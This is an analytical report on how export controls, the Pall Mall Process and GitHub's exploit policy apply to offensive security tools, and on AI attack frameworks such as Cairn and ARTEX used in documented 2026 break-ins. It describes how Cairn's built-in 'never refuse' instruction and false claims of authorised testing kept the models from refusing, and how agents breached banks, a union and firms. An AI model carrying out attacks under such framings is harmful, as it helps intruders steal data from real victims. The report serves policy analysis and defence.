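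The new entry controlled products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, such as the surveillance toolkits sold by the company Hacking Team, but not the intrusion software itself. It also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include proofs of concept. People involved in the negotiations told the legal website Just Security that they meant to curb the trade in surveillance systems, not to restrict the exploits that security researchers use. But the definition of intrusion software is based on what the code does, and a red-team framework does much the same things as police spyware.

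### Why the US draft alarmed researchers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in May 2015. According to Hinck, the bureau said that licences would be needed for commercial penetration testing products and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or given to a foreign national. The draft had no exception for security research. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have had to wait for a licence before showing the company how the attack worked.

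The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts them into three main complaints: the controls covered more than intended, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, pointed out that the definition also fitted defensive products that alter other programs to protect them.

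The department withdrew the draft. American negotiators failed to get the wording changed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The new text covers software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas the old text covered anything designed to operate or communicate with it. The new text also exempts technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

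Both exemptions depend on who receives the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that the recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw, dealing with the incident, or coordinating that work. This includes a vendor's engineers and a company's own defenders, but not a foreign researcher who is merely interested.

### What the US and EU rules require

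The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar entry. It comes with a broad licence exception, under which most sales need no application. An exporter still needs a licence to supply:

- anyone in a few embargoed countries;
- government bodies in a longer list of countries, with narrow exceptions;
- private customers in a shorter list that includes China, unless they are, for example, banks, insurers, hospitals or subsidiaries of US companies, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

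The exception is also unavailable to an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission. Many commercial testing tools encrypt their traffic, so they fall under older encryption rules. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) reports that the final version of May 2022 added the same restriction to the encryption exception to close a potential loophole.

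The bureau says the rule doesn't control exploits themselves, even unpublished ones, or scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them. A tester can also take controlled software to most countries on a laptop for a temporary job.

The EU has listed intrusion software in its export controls since 2015. Happe and colleagues note that the current law, Regulation 2021/821, treats it as a controlled dual-use item, so exporters need a licence. They also report criticism that the Wassenaar and EU controls hinder routine work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders.

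### Free code is outside the rules

The bureau's FAQ states that publicly available software is not subject to the US export regulations. The EU's control list also exempts software in the public domain. The table shows how the FAQ applies to a hypothetical framework that would otherwise be controlled.

| How the American maker supplies it | Treatment under the US rule |
|---|---|
| Publishes all the code for free | Outside the rule, whoever downloads it |
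| Sells an unpublished version to a Canadian bank | No licence, unless the maker has reason to expect misuse |
| Sells an unpublished version to a Chinese government agency | Licence required |
| Emails unpublished code to a private researcher in China | Licence required, unless an exemption applies |
| Runs it on a US server to test a foreign client | Not an export of the software |

Export rules therefore burden people who sell a tool or share it privately, but not those who release it to everyone. Fortra has to consider who is buying Cobalt Strike and where they are. Bishop Fox can make Sliver, which a Russian intelligence service later used, available to anyone in the world.

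This probably doesn't tempt many companies to publish, since a firm that depends on sales won't give its product away to avoid paperwork. The researcher in the fourth row may need a licence to share a tool with a few trusted colleagues but not to post it online, even though sharing it privately is more cautious. Some research intended for publication is exempt, which helps academics more than private groups that want to keep their tools to themselves. If the most advanced work moves into vetted groups, as IBM's Patrick Fussell expects, groups with members in several countries will have to deal with these rules.

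There is a reasonable case for exempting published software from export rules. A licence can't keep a program from someone who can already download it, and the surveillance companies that worried Britain and France in 2013 did not want to publish their products. But export rules with this exemption can't stop anyone from publishing another framework like Empire.

An open agent framework would be exempt for the same reason, and an unpublished one might also fall outside the rule. The bureau says the rule covers testing tools specially designed to launch exploits or other malware, but only if they are also designed to avoid detection. Cochise, Happe and Cito's small framework, mostly plans tasks and passes commands to third-party tools, so a private version would probably not be covered. A commercial agent that came with its own implants and ways to evade antivirus software would be much more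 likely to need a licence. The bureau's answers predate such products and don't mention language models.

### The Pall Mall Process

Governments have since discussed AI in the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024 to address commercial hacking tools. The initiative covers spyware as well as services such as exploit development and command and control, according to the trade association techUK (2025).

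The initiative's code of practice for states, Pall Mall Process (2025), warns that AI is likely to make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor and regulate, though it can also help defenders. Supporters agree to apply export controls where applicable, look for ways to update them, and define legitimate uses such as penetration testing. The code is voluntary and includes no guidance for developers of free agent frameworks.

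Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, including the United States. The guidelines call on companies to vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. They carry no penalties, and any pressure to comply is supposed to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) adds that civil society groups had asked for mandatory "kill switches" that can disable a tool after sale.

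Most of this assumes that a supplier has customers, but someone who posts a framework on GitHub has no customers to vet and no support to withdraw. The 2025 code defines proliferation as uncontrolled dissemination that significantly widens access. That definition fits open publication fairly well, but the code applies the term only to commercial capabilities. A Lawfare article argued that the process should expand to non-commercial tools. Governments may still take this up, since AI was a main topic at the November meeting and the French foreign ministry listed it as a question for further work.

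It isn't clear that the process has achieved much, even for commercial tools. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from the industry coalition Cybersecurity Tech Accord, cites a study that found little evidence that any country that signed the 2025 code had changed its behaviour. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but nobody has a clear way to track them. Some changes may therefore have gone unnoticed.

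### GitHub removes the ProxyLogon code

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers, including Chinese state groups, were already exploiting them. Just over a week later Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws, including ProxyLogon. GitHub removed it within hours, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

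GitHub told Jang that the code violated its Acceptable Use Policies, and said publicly that the flaw was recent and under active attack. Jang told CyberScoop that publishing the code would prompt organisations to act. He also said the code didn't work as posted, though Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) describes it as needing only slight modification. Having to modify the code would delay a careless copier longer than a ransomware gang.

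Microsoft owns GitHub, so the removal looked self-serving. Some researchers said GitHub allowed exploits for patched flaws in other companies' products but removed one for Microsoft's. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, replied that GitHub had also removed exploits for patched flaws in other companies' software, and he doubted that Microsoft was involved. If he was right about the earlier removals, GitHub wasn't applying a simple double standard. But Microsoft declined to comment and GitHub didn't answer the reporter, so outsiders couldn't check how the decision was made.

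People also disagreed about whether the removal helped. Cyentia's figures suggest that a week after a patch is released, most organisations still have most of their machines to fix, so a delay could have been valuable. However, Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reports that the code stayed available on GitLab, a competing site. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* objects that the removal prevented defenders from analysing the exploit while attacks continued, but also says it would be foolish to think that nobody could still get the code. The second point weakens the first, because if attackers could find a copy on GitLab, so could defenders. The removal therefore probably did less harm, and less good, than either side thought.

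### The test GitHub adopted

In April 2021, GitHub proposed clearer rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) and invited comments until 1 June. Three days after the deadline, it published the final version in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). Under these rules, GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security research, assumes that the people who post it mean well, and allows users to appeal restrictions.

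GitHub applies separate tests to plainly malicious use and to dual-use code. It prohibits using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example to run a command-and-control server. It defines technical harms as "overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service, or data loss", provided that the material had no dual-use purpose before the abuse.

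GitHub may restrict dual-use code only in rare cases of "very widespread abuse", and only to disrupt an ongoing unlawful attack or malware campaign that is using GitHub to deliver the exploit or malware. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the code. GitHub removes code only as a last resort, makes restrictions temporary where feasible, and tries to contact the owner.

A login requirement can interrupt an attack in which malware on thousands of victims' machines automatically downloads its next component from GitHub. It does little to stop a person who downloads a tool once and keeps it, because anyone can open an account.

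For the same reason, the new test might not have justified removing Jang's code. The worry in March 2021 was that criminals would learn from the exploit or copy it, not that their malware would download it from his page during each attack. Read literally, the policy allows GitHub to act when a page is being used to deliver attacks, but not just because a program is useful to attackers.

The policy has changed little since. The version online in July 2026 has the same definition of technical harm that The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021) quoted, and the same preference for requiring a login over removing content. It has no separate rule for AI.

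The test would usually favour leaving an AI attack framework up. An attacker downloads the framework, connects it to a model and runs it from another machine, so GitHub plays no part in the attack. GitHub would have a stronger case for removal if the framework kept downloading attack modules from the site during intrusions. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI were taken down by their own makers in 2026, so their withdrawal didn't settle how GitHub would read its policy.

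### Two kinds of outside limit

| | US export rule | GitHub's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unpublished tools and technology sent abroad | Code on GitHub, published or not |
| Speed | More than eight years from the Wassenaar entry to a rule in force | Hours in the ProxyLogon case, before the new policy |
| Chance to object | Public comments on the draft; licence applications in individual cases | Public comments on the draft; appeals against individual restrictions |
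| Copies already made | No control over public copies | No control over copies elsewhere, and no permanent purge of copies on GitHub |

GitHub can act on the public code that export rules exempt, and it can do so before many people have copied it, when a removal is most likely to matter. Once a tool has 1,500 forks, as Empire does, restricting one page will inconvenience very few attackers. But under its policy, GitHub waits for very widespread abuse, and by then the copies will usually exist. The delay protects researchers from having their work removed on a guess about how criminals might use it, which many researchers thought had happened to Jang.

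## HexStrike AI, Villager and Cairn: from early warnings to recorded break-ins

GitHub restricts a dual-use tool only after very widespread abuse, but people who publish attack agents have to decide whether to release them long before anyone can measure abuse. In 2025, they had little more than forecasts to guide them. That summer, developers released two free AI attack frameworks, HexStrike AI and Villager, and security companies soon warned that criminals would adopt them. By autumn 2026, investigators were reading records of real break-ins by people using a third framework, Cairn.

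### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI, released in August 2025, connects a general-purpose language model to more than 150 existing security tools. It uses an MCP server, a program that gives the model a list of the tools with each one's name, purpose and required inputs. If an authorised tester asks the model to check a company's website, for example, the model picks a scanner from the list and fills in the site's address, and the server runs the scanner and returns the output.

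An experienced tester could already run these tools by hand, but each has its own options and output style, and few people know 150 of them well. Metasploit made exploits easier to use by giving them a common interface. HexStrike does something similar for entire programs, and because the model operates the interface, the user can give instructions in plain English.

In early September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing HexStrike. Days earlier, Citrix had disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many organisations use to give staff remote access. Some posters claimed to have used HexStrike to exploit the flaws, and some offered vulnerable NetScaler machines for sale. Check Point warned that tools like this could cut the time needed to exploit a new flaw from days to minutes.

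The posts were good evidence that criminals were interested in HexStrike, but they did little to show that anyone had broken in with it. People who sell access to other people's networks have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and they can find vulnerable machines with an ordinary scan. Attackers had also been exploiting one of the three flaws before Citrix announced it, so a hacked NetScaler machine wasn't evidence that HexStrike had been used. Check Point did not report finding traces of HexStrike in any investigated intrusion.

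### Villager and its 11,000 downloads

Villager appeared in July 2025 on the Python Package Index, a public library of code for programmers. It combines the testing tools of Kali Linux with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Straiker, which sells security for AI systems, counted about 11,000 downloads in two months and predicted that Villager, like Cobalt Strike, would go from being a legitimate testing tool to one widely used by criminals.

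The download count doesn't show how likely that was. It records each time a computer fetches the package, regardless of who owns the computer or what happens next. Security companies download new attack tools to study them, and other sites automatically copy the whole library. A test server that reinstalls the package every night would add about 60 downloads in two months without anyone attacking anything. The count can also greatly understate the harm, because someone who downloads a framework once can pass it to friends or use it against a thousand targets.

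The comparison with Cobalt Strike was also inexact, because Villager was free from the start and had no licence to crack or enforce. Its path would have been more like that of Empire or Sliver.

### How Cairn works

Cairn is also open-source. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), by Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, describes it as a general problem-solving engine that people can use for penetration testing. A user creates a project with a starting point and a goal, such as a company's web address and the instruction to gain access. AI agents then alternate between what Cairn calls "facts" (things they have discovered) and "intents" (things they have decided to try). They post every fact to a board that all the project's agents can read. The user can add hints to the board.

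The board helps when an attack fails. If one agent finds that a login page is secure but notices the address of a forgotten test server, another can start from that server without repeating the first agent's work. The project continues until the model judges that the goal has been met, the agents run out of options, or the user stops it.

### Twenty-five operations by one team

The most detailed account of spying with Cairn is *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Mirko Zorz summarises its findings in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access to, or took data from, 10 of them. Seven of the targets were in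 the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. Unit 42 believes, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China.

It also believes one person or a small team ran all 25 operations, with simultaneous attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, and the attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

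Several of the break-ins were serious. At a teachers' union in the United States, Cairn logged access to more than a million members' records. At an industry standards body, the agents tried likely passwords across many accounts and found dozens that worked, and the attackers overwrote a document that was part of an ongoing vote on a standard. At a semiconductor company, a guessed password led to new administrator accounts.

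People still did some of the work. One task against a semiconductor equipment supplier included the addresses of the company's remote-access gateways and passwords shared by groups of its staff, which somebody must have collected beforehand. The attackers also used a modified fork of Cairn with a pack of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. The 10 break-ins are therefore evidence of what a capable team can do with Cairn, and a beginner using the public version might do much worse.

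Thirteen operations used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and twelve used two versions of DeepSeek V4. The attackers seem to have compared the DeepSeek versions, since they switched to the stronger one to retry targets where the weaker one had failed. No model refused. Cairn's standard instructions tell the model never to refuse a task, and the attackers added a claim that every job was authorised testing. Each operation also produced a document stating that the client had approved it. A model that can see only these instructions has no reliable way to check such a claim.

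### A hundred companies for $5,000

Most of the evidence about criminals is available because they were careless. Cairn has a web-based control panel, which some users leave open to the internet without a password. Snorre found more than 20 such panels that he judged were probably being used maliciously, and he could read the targets, the instructions, the stolen passwords and whether each attack had worked.

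This is much better evidence than a count of Cobalt Strike servers, from which you usually can't tell an attacker from an authorised tester. Snorre could often tell them apart by reading the tasks. He also found many apparently legitimate tests among the open panels, so some red teams were exposing their clients' weaknesses to anyone who looked.

The busiest group used Chinese and had 14 panels with more than 1,100 attack projects. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a republished Reuters story by Raphael Satter, gives slightly later figures for what appears to be the same operation and attributes it to a single hacker. The hacker started on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By the middle of October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies,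 including the farm equipment maker Deere. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Snorre estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units in which providers charge for a model's work. The campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The table compares the two campaigns. The rates and the cost per target follow from the published figures.

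| | Intelligence campaign (Unit 42) | Online shops (Snorre and Reuters) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 19 organisations | More than 1,200 sites |
| Breached | 10 organisations | More than 100 companies |
| Success rate | At most 53% | About 8%, or one in twelve |
| Estimated model costs | Not published | About $5,000 |
| Cost per target | Unknown | About $4 |
| Cost per breach | Unknown | About $50 |
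| Duration | 20 minutes to more than 50 hours per operation | Typically around 23 hours per successful intrusion |

The $50 includes the cost of failed attempts, since it is the total bill divided by the number of successes. An attacker who pays $4 a try can afford to fail eleven times out of twelve. The low cost also makes it worth attacking businesses that a skilled intruder would once have ignored because the work would have cost more than it earned.

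A hundred intrusions of 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and the campaign had been running for about three weeks. No individual could have kept that many attacks going at once. But a good human intruder might need far fewer hours per site, so we can't use this total to work out how many people the agents replaced.

The two success rates aren't a sound basis for ranking the attackers or their models. Unit 42's team chose its targets, sometimes gave the agents inside information, and returned to some targets that had withstood earlier attacks. The shop campaign went through a long list of sites and gave each one much less attention. Some of its 1,200 attempts may have been unfinished when Reuters counted them.

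### What the $50 leaves out

The estimate covers tokens but not the rented servers, the setup work or the preparation of the target list. One typical task that Snorre translated describes its targets as confirmed shopping sites with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, where a browser automation tool had verified that customers could place orders. Somebody had to build the system that selected and checked those sites, though its cost per site may have been tiny.

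The attacker may also have paid less than $5,000, since the value of the tokens is an estimate of what they would cost a legitimate customer. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Amazon found users of another framework, ARTEX, stealing access to AI models and using it for further attacks. Nobody has reported that this hacker did the same.

The bigger unknown is what the attacker gained. Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, was stolen. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack affected a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by one of its suppliers. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other companies on the list didn't reply. A hundred break-ins like these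 could do less damage than the one at the teachers' union.

Some of the recorded successes may also be wrong, because a model can mistakenly report that it met its goal. But even if half of the hundred breaches never happened, the cost per breach would still be only about $100.

Open panels also give a skewed picture of who uses Cairn, since careful attackers close theirs. Snorre saw no obvious state-backed activity in October and said such groups presumably know how to secure a dashboard. Less than four weeks later, Unit 42 published its account of apparent Chinese intelligence collection. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three criminal groups sought money or lasting access to victims' systems. One user Snorre observed stole a trove of credit card data, and another tried to get the agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

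### Google's report and an unknown flaw

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the misuse of AI from Google and other companies, on 16 November, four days after Unit 42's account. Sabin reports that Google saw attackers use Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, describes intrusions at several aerospace companies and adds that Google considered Cairn good at getting from a target's internet address to the attacker's final objective. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the aerospace cases confirm that attackers use Cairn but don't show how often it works.

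Google's report also covered another system, which it called exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that these tools favor speed over stealth and leave conspicuous traces. Whether the attack was the first fully automated one depends on what counts as full automation. Snorre had already told Reuters that Cairn's agents could complete complex intrusions without human intervention, although people had chosen the targets and written the instructions.

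Noise makes an attack easier to notice, but that only helps defenders who can respond in time. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that criminals may only need to steal something valuable before anyone stops them. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year has more to lose from being noisy, so noise may matter more to the attackers Unit 42 described than to the hacker who went after online shops.

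Cairn's agents may also have found at least one previously unknown flaw. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that agents directed by Cairn exploited such a flaw in an AI application for medical imaging, after a day of failed attempts to break in. Greig reports Amazon's allegation that Chinese attackers used Cairn to discover an unknown flaw while breaching several Asian universities. The two reports appeared about a week apart and may well describe the same case, so it would be unwise to count them as two discoveries.

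### The author's reply

Cairn's author, known online as le1xia0, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X quoted by Claims Journal, the author said that Cairn is "an innovative type of multi-agent architecture and was not designed for hacking attacks", and that harmful use was not the intention. In the quoted part of the post, the author doesn't promise to change the code or who can download it. The makers of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, by contrast, took their code down.

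Snorre's description partly supports Cairn's author, because an engine that works from a starting point to a goal could serve many other purposes, and the attackers Unit 42 described had to add their own exploitation skills. But Cairn's standard instruction never to refuse is harder to excuse, because it helps attackers every time and is rarely needed for harmless tasks such as logic puzzles. The author could remove it without making Cairn any worse at solving problems, though an attacker could put it back in a minute.

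The author's intentions also don't determine whether publishing Cairn was a good idea. PowerShell Empire's developers did intend their tool for security testing, and attackers used it anyway.

### CISA's alert

In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA named five frameworks it had seen attackers use: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. It offered these as examples, so the list may be incomplete. Greig reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached. CISA also didn't give the number of incidents for each framework, so the alert can't be used to work out how many involved HexStrike.

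The alert refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents". US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the term doesn't mean that the agents are more intelligent than people. Cairn's users ran it on ordinary commercial and open-weight models. A Canadian advisory that CISA recommends still calls such programs "ai-enabled tools".

Unit 42's findings fit CISA's judgement that the frameworks add speed and scale but no new techniques. Most of the weaknesses in the campaign Unit 42 studied were familiar, such as default passwords and old, published flaws, so defences that worked before should still work. CISA's recommendations include putting fewer systems on the internet, installing patches promptly and using login methods that a stolen password alone can't defeat. Such login methods would probably have blocked some of the break-ins Unit 42 studied.

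The medical imaging case is an exception, because no patch exists for a flaw nobody knows about. Snorre also described agents that found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched for related systems and discovered a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported tricking the server into running their commands. He told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning beyond an amateur who runs other people's programs. CISA's judgement may hold for most attacks but not for a few of the most damaging ones. Even where it holds, an agent that tries every familiar weakness can find one that a hurried human would miss.

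Fast, large-scale attacks can also overwhelm the people who respond to them. Incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches in the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig. Hultquist said some firms were turning victims away. Not all of the increase can be attributed to AI frameworks, since large attacks still happen without them. Sabin describes malware that infected about 178 major websites through a single supplier in less than a day, apparently without AI.

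### How the 2025 warnings fared

CISA's alert confirms Check Point's prediction that attackers would use HexStrike. But the alert came almost fifteen months later and gives no figures, so it can't show whether the forum posts of September 2025 were true.

The warning about speed has been less accurate so far. In the shop campaign, a successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. The shortest time Greig reports is under three hours, in cases handled by Canadian officials where attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. That is still longer than the minutes Check Point warned of, though the comparison is slightly unfair because Check Point was writing about exploiting a newly announced flaw, not breaking into a company from scratch. The main change in the Cairn records is how many targets one person can attack at once.

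Straiker seems to have anticipated the kind of tool attackers would use, though not, at least so far, the specific one. Attackers took up a free framework and ran it with DeepSeek's models, much as Straiker had feared, but Villager isn't among the five frameworks CISA named. Anyone judging the danger by Villager alone would have concluded in mid-2026 that the warning was a false alarm.

Two correct predictions also don't show that security companies forecast reliably. They sell protection against the threats they describe, and they warn about many tools that attackers never adopt. To judge their record, someone would have to list every such warning from 2025, including the forgotten ones, and check how many came true.

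The delay may have had more to do with models than with frameworks, since the models that made Cochise so much more successful came out only after both warnings. A careful test of HexStrike or Villager at release could therefore have shown little danger and still been a poor guide to the risk over the following year. By the time better models arrived, people had already downloaded Villager thousands of times.

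## ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI: what happened after the code was withdrawn

Cairn's developer left its code online after attackers used it, but the developers of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI withdrew theirs in autumn 2026. Their withdrawals test whether an open attack framework can be recalled. ARTEX is the better case to study because internet scans cover the weeks before and after its developer removed the code.

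### What attackers did with ARTEX

A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in late July 2026. Censys, an internet-scanning company, describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of ScopeSentry, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. ScopeSentry, an earlier program by the same developer, finds an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for weaknesses.

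Attackers had adopted ARTEX by August, according to the FBI's notice of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI lists ten sectors that they targeted with it: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law.

In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. TechRadar reports that the security company CrowdStrike traced break-ins at two banks to someone it believed was a Chinese criminal, not a state group. The intruder got in through a loan enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at the other. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding such entry points, which security teams give less attention than a company's main website.

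The other case the FBI singles out involved ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI's notice states that the attack "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning customers' separate accounts in a cloud service. But *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026), citing Microsoft, reports that the agents attempted to sign in to that many. The agents also took over the identities of ConnectWise applications and used them to enter some customers' systems. The FBI seems to have corrected its notice, since the copy in *FBI warning* (Salina Post, 2026), published six days after the original, says "attempted sign-ins" instead of "access". The number of customers whose systems the attackers entered remains unknown and could be far below 2,250.

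Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. In several cases the group gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI's widely quoted three-hour figure appears to come from this investigation, so it reflects the fastest work of one state-aligned group, not what a typical ARTEX user achieves.

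Sabin reports that CrowdStrike also tracked Vapor Panda, a China-based group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, and the attackers planted malware at nine of the organisations. The ARTEX users whom Amazon caught stealing access to AI models belonged to several China-linked groups and used that access to search for more credentials to steal. Greig adds that another campaign in Amazon's report used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

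Although ARTEX works with any large language model, the FBI says attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and cheap, and had no visible safeguards when the user described the job as penetration testing. The South Korean attacker used a Flash model for most of the work and ran Claude Code and Grok alongside it.

The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. That may be true, but the best-documented cases are weak evidence for it because two of the three involve established groups. The South Korean attacker fits the description better. This person left prompts, session histories and settings in folders open to anyone on the internet, which helped CrowdStrike find the operation.

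A second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. It adds law enforcement to the list of targets and calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI also announced no arrests or charges.

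### Counting consoles

CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean attacks on 7 October. The next day Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub and announced that it would become closed source, with no further public releases. By then other people had copies. The FBI's November notice mentions forks, translated versions, archived copies and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. It isn't clear who sells ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News lists a program with almost the same name among the renamed forks, so ARTEX PRO may not be the original developer's product.

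Researchers measured what happened after the code was withdrawn by counting ARTEX consoles. Each ARTEX user has to host one, and many leave it open to the internet, as some Cairn users do with their control panels.

Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that Censys had counted 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles on 5 November. Greig traces the FBI's figure of more than 1,600 to the same Censys research. Censys updated its post on 9 November, so the FBI may have used a newer total.

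A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gave a much larger number. It links the count to Intezer, the company where Paul Litvak made his map of public tools. The researchers searched nearly six months of internet scans for the icon that browsers display for an ARTEX console. Translated versions and renamed forks use the same icon, so the search finds them too.

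| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Hosts with an exposed console in early November | 1,465 |
| FBI | The same research, possibly a later total | Over 1,600 |
| The Hacker News | All addresses with an exposed console at any time from 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| The Hacker News | Addresses first seen after the removal | 7,596 |
| The Hacker News | Addresses online in the last week of the data | About 4,200 |

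The first and third rows count consoles differently, so the almost sixfold difference between them doesn't mean ARTEX grew that much in three weeks. Censys counted the consoles it could see in early November, while the larger total includes every console that had ever appeared, even if it vanished the next day. After the removal, 900 to 1,300 new consoles appeared each week. At that rate, the running total would already have passed 4,000 when Censys published.

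The 4,200 consoles online in the final week are a fairer comparison with Censys's figure, and they suggest that the number of ARTEX consoles roughly tripled during November. The comparison is still approximate because the two teams used different scanners, and a count over a whole week includes consoles that were never online at the same time.

Both counts also treat separate addresses as separate consoles, so an operator who moves to a new server appears twice. Censys found that about 650 of its 1,465 hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, leaving about 815 distinct installations. If a few operators also ran hundreds of machines each in the later data, the number of people using ARTEX could be well below 8,427. But neither team could see consoles behind a firewall, where careful attackers would put them.

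A console also doesn't show what its owner is doing. Researchers and red teams run ARTEX too, and researchers had an obvious reason to install it just after it appeared in the news. TechRadar opens its article with "around 1,500 malicious instances", but later reports Censys's warning that not all of them are malicious. Censys found other common attack tools, such as Cobalt Strike, on 155 of the hosts, but a red team's server would often have them as well.

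### Did the removal backfire?

The number of new ARTEX consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to around a thousand a week after 8 October. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that the opposite happened, but most of the increase might have happened without the removal.

The researchers' totals imply that 831 consoles appeared before the removal. Very few date from August, so nearly 800 must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, an average of more than 140 a week. If, for illustration, the number of new consoles had doubled every week from 10 at the end of August, the total would have reached a little over 800 by 7 October, close to the researchers' total. The number of new consoles a week would then have passed 1,200 by the middle of the month even if Autumn-27 had done nothing.

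After the removal, the weekly number stayed between 900 and 1,300 and did not keep doubling. The removal may have worked, or most of the people who wanted ARTEX may have installed it by then, or the real growth before October may have looked nothing like steady doubling. The figures show that the removal didn't stop new people from installing ARTEX, but they can't show whether it sped up or slowed adoption.

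Publicity may also have been a cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the removal because the CrowdStrike report came out just one day before it. An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the day the original was removed. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The original had received an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 in ten weeks.

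The FBI's November notice brought far more attention. It came out during unrelated outages at Microsoft, American banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, and some social media users linked the two, though officials did not. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that a post about the notice from the FBI's Dallas office had more than 5 million views by 17 November. Three days later, people were forking the English translation about once every two minutes. If that pace lasted all day, it added roughly 720 forks, a tenth of the translation's total by 24 November.

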